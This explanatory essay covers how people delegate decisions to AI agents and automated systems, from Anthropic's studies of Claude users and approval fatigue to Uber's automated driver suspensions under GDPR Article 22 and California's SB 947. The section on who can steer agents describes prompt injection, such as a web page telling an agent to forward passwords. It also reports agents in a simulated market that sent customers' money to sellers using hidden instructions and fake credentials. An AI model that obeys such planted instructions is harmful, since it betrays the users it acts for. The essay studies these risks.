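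An agent that acts unprompted can make its owner more or less aware of decisions. When the Dot points out the price drop on the television, it gives its owner a choice that few people would have known they had. But if the agent starts making such choices without asking, its owner may never learn that there was anything to decide. Some users also don't choose to have an agent, because OpenAI switches Dots on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

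### Asking Claude what to do

The largest study of people handing personal decisions to a chatbot comes partly from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

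- Reality distortion: the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming Leila's suspicion that her brother is plotting against her.
- Value judgement distortion: the user leaves moral verdicts to the chatbot, such as whether her brother is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or acts that ought to express her values, such as the reply to her brother.

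Each conversation got a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. For action distortion, a user who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps the final say counts as mild. One who regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions counts as moderate, and one who outsources many decisions across different parts of life counts as severe. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. With only four levels that is a loose standard, so the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study are rough:

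| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions was the most common pattern at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level. Far more people therefore let Claude make an occasional decision than rely on it to run their lives. Severe cases could still be numerous. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

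In one group of conversations, users collected ready-made romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. The users mostly asked for these scripts, and Anthropic stresses that Claude was complying rather than pushing them. Sharma and colleagues also accept that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. By their definition, Leila is not disempowered if Claude's reply says what she would have wanted to say. But she can only know whether it does by comparing it with her own view, and someone who asks for the next script as soon as she has sent the last one may not have formed a view.

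### Ratings and regret

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Users may simply have found the advice good, and people who rate conversations are not typical, but there is no sign in the ratings that users disliked handing over their judgement.

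Users rated conversations below average when the transcript contained signs that they had acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, then come back with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Such signs appeared in about 1 in 5,600 of the conversations from December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, people like these exchanges at the time but rate them poorly once they have acted on them.

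That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The researchers recognised these cases largely by expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost inevitable. They saw each conversation in isolation and could not count the people who sent Claude's words and were happy with the result, or those who regretted a message but never told Claude. The study shows that some people regret such messages, probably more than the researchers could detect, but it doesn't show what share of senders do. To find out, someone would have to ask a random sample of users a few weeks later whether they would send the message again, and ask the same of people who had written their own.

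Regret is also a poor warning sign when people don't know they have been misled. Users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving high ratings, and most still held the beliefs.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The best data on how people supervise agents come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

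Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

Part of the increase would occur even if nobody became more attentive. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing the next one, so only a user who has given up approvals needs to interrupt. The reasons for interrupting give better evidence that people were following the work. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). But these figures leave out harmful actions that users failed to notice,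 which would show whether users were still in control.

Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time or can repair the damage. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, but Leila can't take back a message her brother has read. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share is presumably higher for a personal agent that sends emails and pays for things.

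### Approving without looking

How much users lose by giving up approvals depends on how well they were reviewing the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show how carefully they reviewed them, since most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

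An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused six of the commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943.

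The testers had no project to protect, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, although different kinds of users may have chosen each mode. Even allowing for these weaknesses, approving commands one at a time seems to protect people very little.

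People are much less compliant on bigger questions. Claude Code can also present a plan before starting work, and users rejected 39% of those plans. Plans leave more room for reasonable disagreement than commands do, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't reflect attention alone. Programmers who give up the small approvals probably gain control if they settle the plan first and can undo the result, but they lose some if they approve everything automatically and check neither the plan nor the result.

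In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Software now makes most of these approval decisions unless the user objects. Claude Code users who had already set a different default kept it, whereas the old feed setting on Facebook and Instagram did not last. Many of the others will stay with the automated check simply because they don't change the setting.

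### The decisions people want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults which tasks they would give to an AI agent. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen scenario per area, which produced 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

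Respondents were most willing to delegate travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37). They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% wanted no AI involvement. The next lowest averages were for creative work, physical health and professional tasks, all just under 2. Respondents were divided on personal finance, where 19% wanted to keep the whole task and 17% wanted to hand all of it over. Across all areas, only 15% of answers favoured complete delegation.

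People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, and those who feared their lives would become less fulfilling wanted it to do slightly less. Worries about privacy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. So people seem to keep some tasks partly because they value doing them, whether or not an agent would do them well.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and a human keeps the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find possible appointment times but to ask before confirming one. The written answers partly support this conclusion. Two thirds asked for help or collaboration, and nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task, but only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The question was how the AI should do the task, so people who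 didn't mention approval weren't necessarily willing to give it up and may have taken it for granted.

These preferences are hypothetical, and they come from people who mostly knew AI well and liked it. They also don't fit well with the Claude study. A quarter of answers about communication favoured handing over the whole task, yet the regrets that Sharma and colleagues found concerned messages to partners and family. This is most likely because "communication" covers very different tasks. The survey's scenarios included translation and appointment scheduling, which most people can delegate without giving up anything they care about. A sensible limit on Leila's agent would therefore depend more on whom it may write to than on whether it may write messages at all.

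### Who else can steer the agent

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for delegation to someone whose motives differ from one's own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply it to AI. They think most current agents have no hidden agenda but can still go wrong by pursuing a badly specified goal. They expect the problem to grow as agents deal with other agents that work for unknown people. Even an agent that is faithful to its user can be easy to deceive.

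Sellers have a reason to exploit this. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market built to study the problem. Agents acting for customers searched for businesses such as restaurants, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and chose which one to pay. When the search worked well, the best models came close to the best available deals. But agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer instead of comparing several, which rewarded sellers for answering quickly rather than offering good value. The researchers also let some sellers use tricks such as invented credentials and hidden instructions. Some models resisted almost all of these, while others sent their customers' money to the manipulative sellers. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and real sellers will have newer tricks.

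The quality of an agent matters even without manipulation. Wheeler and colleagues cite negotiation experiments in which consumers who relied on weaker models did systematically worse. They also mention an agent that people talked into giving unwarranted discounts while it ran a small shop for a month, so buyers can influence a seller's agent too.

The company that provides an agent may have its own interests. It could favour shops that pay it a commission, or train its models to please users. Companies often train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations in which they gave up some judgement. To see whether training passes this preference on to chatbots, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations. Choosing the answers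 it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's method, though a system meant to protect users' judgement should have lowered that share.

Outsiders can also plant instructions in what an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's passwords. The testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 such attacks ten times each on several coding agents. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with an automated check on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with a similar check and 19% with full access. The test did not include the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI had updated its check by the time the results appeared. A failure rate of a few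 per cent would be serious if an agent read hundreds of pages a day and many of them contained attacks.

Experimenters have also studied whether AI can persuade people directly, but a seller who steers Leila's agent doesn't need to persuade Leila. If she asks for a washing machine and a fake award leads the agent to pick one, she sees only that machine, a price and a button. She knows that she is deciding and can refuse, and nobody has exploited a weakness in her judgement. But she has no information about the machines the agent passed over, so the manipulation reduces her competence and her real alternatives. An approval screen that shows only the item and the total won't correct that.

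### Designs that hand the decision back

An agent's designers partly decide how much it does without asking the user. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that they can choose its level of autonomy deliberately, and that autonomy does not have to rise with the agent's abilities. For example, they can make an agent ask for approval before it completes a purchase, even if it could do so alone.

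It is hard to decide when an agent should stop and ask for approval, because every extra request makes people less careful with the others. Tomašev and colleagues would put stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. They add that someone has to establish how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. If Leila has three agents that each ask her 20 questions a day, she gets 60 requests, which is past the point where testers in Anthropic's experiment were catching about one dangerous command in 20. Her agents should instead ask her about a few whole plans and a few irreversible steps.

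The content of the request matters as well. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a one-word approval can be a real decision if the reasons are on record and the person has read them, but is a rubber stamp if nobody could find the reasons even if they tried. An explanation alone isn't enough. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people accept an AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. His remedy is to record, for every important choice, what would have changed it. The agent could note that it picked the washing machine because the gap in the kitchen is 60 cm wide, which Leila can check with a tape measure, and that it would have picked a cheaper one if the gap were 65 cm. Lumbroso's examples come mostly from his own projects, so it remains untested whether such notes would keep ordinary users attentive.

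Spending limits avoid repeated requests for approval. Leila decides once how much she is willing to lose, and the limit then applies without further effort. It has to cover a period as well as a single purchase, because an agent limited to $100 per purchase can still spend $1,000 in ten purchases. A limit caps the damage from a bad choice but doesn't improve the choice, so a seller who has learned how to steer agents can steer them just as well toward a $95 purchase.

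An undo function lets people judge results instead of proposals, which is often easier. They have to notice a mistake while they can still reverse it, so the agent must keep a clear record of what it has done. One person Wheeler and colleagues surveyed wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof. Messages that can't be recalled after delivery can be made reversible by delaying them. Some of the Claude users who sent drafted messages regretted them instantly, and even a few minutes' delay might have let them cancel.

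The remaining option is to keep the software out of certain decisions. Bhatt and Sargeant proposed this for organisations under the name algorithmic resignation, and an organisation can vary it by task and by person. A law firm might let staff use a chatbot for internal research but not for dealing with clients. A hospital might give junior doctors more help from AI than senior ones, although it could also nudge overconfident senior doctors to look at the AI's prediction. Individuals can do the same. Leila could bar her agent from answering anyone in her family, which would also keep her in practice at a skill she may not want to lose.

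Such a rule produces no prompts, so it can't cause approval fatigue, and she can make it when she is calm instead of in the middle of a quarrel. But she loses the agent's help on days when she would have welcomed it, and the agent has to recognise which messages the rule covers. She also needs the company to keep the rule in place through updates and changes to default settings.

A chatbot can step back in a similar way, by asking Leila what she wants from her brother instead of giving a verdict on him. Companies have little commercial reason to build such a chatbot if users rate the verdict higher. Users who would prefer to be asked may also have trouble finding one that does this. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 leading agents, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society.

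## Uber's automatic driver suspensions and the European right to human intervention

According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software blocked the accounts of European drivers between 2018 and 2022, preventing them from working through the app, without any human looking at the case first. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It relied mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. Article 22 restricts the decisions that software may make alone. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet.

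### What Article 22 covers

Advisera's *Article 22* reproduces the GDPR provision that gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suppose Karim, an Uber driver in Lyon, takes a longer route because a road is closed. The company's software treats the detour as an attempt to inflate the fare, and his account stops working.

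Article 22 applies only if there was a decision about Karim. Locking him out of the app automatically is a decision, but a flag that puts his trip in a queue for an employee to examine would usually be only a step towards one.

The decision must also be solely automated. The EU's data protection regulators don't count symbolic human involvement (Metikoš, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2023), so a company can't escape the rule by having someone click "confirm".

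Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Ending Karim's contract has a legal effect. Blocking his account for a weekend may leave the contract intact, but it stops him earning, which is hard to call minor. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU Court of Justice has read it as a prohibition, so it protects Karim even if he has never heard of it. Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

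When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Article 22 can protect Karim in two ways. If no exception applies, a human must decide whether to block his account. If the contract or consent exception applies, the software may block him, and he can then ask for a human to review the case. Strictly speaking, the phrase "right to human intervention" describes only the second protection.

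### Two employees in Kraków

Before the fine, British and Portuguese drivers had sued Uber in the Amsterdam courts over permanent deactivations for alleged fraud. Uber argued that humans had made those decisions. De Clercq reports that the company told the Amsterdam District Court that software only raised the suspicion, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees on that team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

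A month later the same court ordered Uber to restore other drivers' accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project* points out that Uber had not appeared in court. It therefore lost by default and nobody tested the drivers' claims, so the ruling is weaker evidence about Uber's methods than a contested ruling would be.

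The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human review more closely in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the cases of four drivers. Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and internal protocols required employees to consider other facts as well. But Uber couldn't explain how employees had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers. The court therefore held that their deactivations were solely automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver beforehand, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened in his case.

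The risk team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court noted that Uber gave no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. It concluded that the reviews had not been shown to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in Fountain Court's translation.

Uber made much the same defence in both courts. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. The Court of Appeal's approach is better, because a rule that two people must agree doesn't show that either of them looked at the case. Putting the burden of proof on Uber is also fair, because Uber holds the records.

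An interview is worth looking for, though it doesn't prove whether the human review was genuine. Two employees could examine a driver's records carefully without calling him, and a company could interview him after it had already decided. But Karim knows about the closed road and the employees in Kraków may not, so if nobody asks him, even a careful reviewer may repeat the software's mistake.

### The fine of August 2026

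The fine arose from a separate complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, made in 2020 to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority investigated, in cooperation with the CNIL. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

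The new decision concerns software that temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it blocked the account permanently. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivation and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which Uber said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber also said it now provides human reviews and lets drivers appeal. The authority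 agrees that the violations have stopped, but that doesn't make the earlier suspensions lawful.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers only one of the five years and one of the two grounds, and it apparently leaves out temporary suspensions. The authority also based the fine on Uber's turnover, not on drivers' losses. A fine that only matched the lost fares would hardly discourage a company of this size. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 1.85% of turnover in 2025, against a maximum of 4%.

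Blocking some accounts before investigating can be reasonable. If someone is committing fraud, each hour of delay may cost passengers money, and banks freeze cards for the same reason. The argument is much weaker for low ratings, which build up over many trips and leave time for someone to call the driver. Even suspected fraud justifies only a short block followed by a prompt review, not a block that lasts until the driver finds a way to complain.

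The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, confirms that Uber has appealed and that no court has made a final decision. Sterling notes that large fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals.

### When a score is already the decision

Uber ran the software and blocked the accounts itself. In lending, one company often calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can deny making the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA.

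A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it reached her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because the lenders decided what to do with a score.

The court rejected that argument. As National Law Review explains, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require it to explain the score to her.

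The ruling did not make every credit score unlawful. The German court that had referred the case still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. The Court of Justice also did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. It based its ruling on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

That finding is suggestive but, as with the bail recommendations in Dane County, we can't tell from agreement alone how much the score mattered. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes. The score changed only eight decisions. A lender could measure its reliance on the score by having staff assess a sample of applications without it and comparing the results. Few applicants could obtain such evidence, so regulators would have to ask for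 it.

The ruling also applies outside banking. If Uber bought a fraud score from another company and nearly always blocked drivers who scored badly, the scoring company could be making an automated decision about Karim, even if an Uber employee took the final step of blocking him.

### What the person can find out

Karim can hardly contest the block unless he learns what caused it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and the Amsterdam drivers relied on it. Uber refused to provide this information, citing trade secrets and the risk that drivers would learn how to evade its fraud checks. The Court of Appeal held that these concerns didn't justify withholding everything. According to Metikoš, the company had to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weights, in enough detail for drivers to understand the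 reasons for the decisions.

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the order for two drivers. It ruled that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' own union, ADCU, reports that Uber had supplied more information only about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic.

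The EU Court of Justice gave a more general answer in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

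The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. This resembles Lumbroso's proposal that agents should record what would have changed their choices. For example, Uber could tell Karim that his account would have stayed open if the trip had been two kilometres shorter, and he could reply that the direct road was closed. If Uber told him only that its software uses "location data and trip history", he would have no specific claim to dispute.

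Explanations of this kind could help a dishonest driver keep his detours just under the limit, so Uber has some reason to worry about evasion. Under the court's solution, a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is fairer than letting the company judge its own claim, but it is slow for someone who has lost his income.

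The Amsterdam Court of Appeal also confined the duty to explain to solely automated decisions. Karim would therefore lose his right to an explanation if an employee had really considered his case, even if the software had supplied nearly all the evidence against him. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading and prefers the Austrian regulator's, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated. His objection is persuasive, because a driver needs to know about a mistaken fraud flag whether or not an employee has looked at it.

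### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Much of this law is based on the assumption that people are better off when a human is involved in decisions about them. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, challenged that assumption in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He writes mainly about decisions by the state, but most of his reasoning also applies to a company like Uber.

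Huq finds no general justification for the right. Software sometimes predicts better than people do, so the right can't rest on accuracy. It can't rest on the wish to take part and hear reasons either, because human officials often decide without listening, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Officials also generalise, so the objection that software treats people as members of a group applies to human decisions too. Huq also concludes that harms to people other than the one judged don't justify a general right.

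He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A fraud score is calibrated if about 90% of the drivers given a 90% likelihood of having cheated did cheat. Courts could enforce such standards, and better software would help everyone subject to its decisions, including people who would never file a complaint.

Some of the evidence from bail courts supports him. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A right to human review could make decisions less accurate if the reviewers were no better than those judges.

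Calibration does little for a driver the software misjudges, though. If 100 drivers each have a 90% score and Uber blocks them all, about ten are innocent, and the score can't show which ten. Karim can help show whether he is one of them, because he has information about his trip that the software lacks. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue for an individual right to challenge automated decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition of fair procedure. They want this right in addition to rules for the system as a whole, so their position is compatible with much of Huq's proposal.

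Contesting a decision doesn't necessarily require a human reviewer. A language model can now read Karim's message, look up the road closure and restore his account, probably faster than an employee in Kraków. The need to contest decisions is therefore a more direct argument for a real hearing than for a human one. The case for a human reviewer has to rest on something else, such as dignity or responsibility.

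Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* gives the usual European version of the dignity argument, in which the law protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the related argument that, in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. Unlike software, a judge can imagine being a defendant because she could one day become one.

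This argument is more convincing for a criminal court than for a ride-hailing company, because a Kraków employee who spends seconds on each case and never speaks to the driver also treats him as an object. But it explains why people might reasonably want a human to make the most serious decisions even if software made fewer mistakes. Karim also has a practical reason to want a human, since an employee who restores or refuses his account can be asked to justify the decision, whereas a company can more easily blame a bad outcome on its software. Huq's critique seems right about a general right to a human decision, but it is weaker against a right to be heard by someone who can correct a mistake.

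### Two revisions of the rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 in the UK version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the new articles, which have been in force since February 2026.

The new rule generally allows significant automated decisions, which the old rule banned unless an exception applied. Tighter restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data. Uber no longer has to show that automatically blocking a driver in London is necessary for his contract. An ordinary legal basis for using his data, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, can be enough.

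In return, the safeguards apply to every significant decision that software makes alone. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and require companies to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

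The European Commission proposed a smaller change, to the contract exception, in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies and regulators have disagreed about whether an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract if a human could have made it instead. The proposal would settle this in the companies' favour by allowing the exception even if a human could have made the decision. It would also reword the rule as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The existing Article 22 stays in force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a new text.

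| | Existing EU rule | Digital Omnibus, as proposed | UK rule since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Permission in the same three cases | Permission, with restrictions for sensitive data |
| Contract exception | Unclear if a human could have decided | Available even if a human could have decided | Needed mainly for sensitive data |
| Human intervention | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | No change | On request, for all significant solely automated decisions |

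Both revisions would move protection from before the decision to after it. The Commission can fairly say that its change brings legal certainty, and an online lender that answers thousands of applications a day could hardly operate if a person had to approve each one. But neither text distinguishes between a loan applicant, who usually loses only time while waiting for a review, and a suspended driver, who loses income until someone answers.

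### What the driver gets back

Karim never had the power to decide whether he could drive for Uber, so no version of Article 22 can return that decision to him. Human review, if it works, moves the decision from Uber's software to Uber's employees. Karim gains a hearing, but under the contract and consent exceptions he gets it only after the software has acted. The EU's Platform Work Directive instead requires a human to make such decisions in the first place.

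A hearing after a suspension can still help a driver a lot if it comes quickly. Suppose Karim earns €120 a day after costs. If someone reviews his case the next morning, he loses one evening's work. If the review takes three weeks of six working days, he loses €2,160 and may still have to pay for his car. Article 22 sets no deadline for the review, and a driver who wins isn't automatically compensated for lost fares.

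The fine does not go to the drivers. The GDPR allows people to claim compensation, but they have to do so separately. According to Sterling, the Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for the drivers. Some of the suspensions date from 2018, and the drivers complained in 2020, so any driver who receives compensation will have waited years.

A hearing is also of little use against decisions that drivers never see. Uber's software decides which driver gets each trip and what it pays. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* sets out a lawsuit in which a Dutch foundation argues that these decisions also violate Article 22. The foundation cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that hourly earnings had fallen for 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The foundation commissioned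 the estimate, and the data came from drivers' own access requests, so these drivers may not be typical. No court has ruled on the claim.

Even if the foundation wins, human intervention would be an odd remedy for decisions about pay and the allocation of work. Karim can't contest a trip the app never offered him, and no team in Kraków could review every trip in Europe. Drivers would probably gain more from Huq's kind of protection, which would set enforceable standards for the whole system and let outsiders test whether Uber meets them.

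## California's limits on dismissal by software and what counts as a human decision

Under Article 22, a driver like Karim may get a human review only after software has blocked his account. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which requires some human review before an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker. Employers can still use software to score and rank workers, but a person must check the result if the employer mainly relies on it for such a decision. The law's value therefore depends largely on how much checking that turns out to involve.

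### What SB 947 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines automated decision systems broadly. They include any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement, and that materially affects people. A ranking of warehouse staff by idle time would probably count, even if nobody calls it AI. But this law requires human review only for discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't stop an employer from letting software alone decide whom to hire or who gets which shift.

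Suppose Rosa works in a warehouse in Fresno, where software measures how long each worker's scanner sits idle and flags the slowest workers for dismissal. Her employer's duties depend on how much weight the flag carries:

- If the flag is the only basis for dismissing her, the employer may not do it.
- If the flag is the primary basis, a human must first corroborate it. The employer may not use the flag if corroboration fails, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
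- If the flag plays a smaller part, nobody has to corroborate it or tell Rosa about it.

The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", and employers have an obvious reason to describe their software's role as small. To counter this, the law shifts the burden of proof once someone shows that the employer used such a system. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. But this clause is carelessly drafted. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the main duties refer to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from an earlier draft that covered app workers, and an employer could try to argue that the burden doesn't shift when it dismisses someone.

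A bigger weakness is what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may look at personnel files, a manager's evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses, but may instead use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". Say Rosa's scanner has a failing battery and recorded 50 idle minutes while she was working. The reviewer opens the log, finds 50 idle minutes, and has corroborated the flag. This check can catch an arithmetic error or a mix-up between two employees, but not an error in the data itself. The law also lets witness interviews include relevant online customer reviews, so an employer could confirm a score built from customer ratings with the reviews that came with them.

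When the employer tells Rosa she is dismissed, it must also give her a separate written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must name a contact, and she can ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. If the description mentions the 50 minutes, she can explain about the battery, but she will already have lost her job. The law gives her no right to a hearing before dismissal or an appeal afterwards.

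The duties begin on 1 July 2027. California's Labor Commissioner may investigate, order temporary relief and issue citations, and public prosecutors can go to court. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can add punitive damages and legal fees. Rosa can't sue under the law herself, as the law professor Robin Feldman points out in a remark quoted in *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026). A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement, as long as the agreement contains its own protection from management by algorithm.

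### What unions and employers wanted

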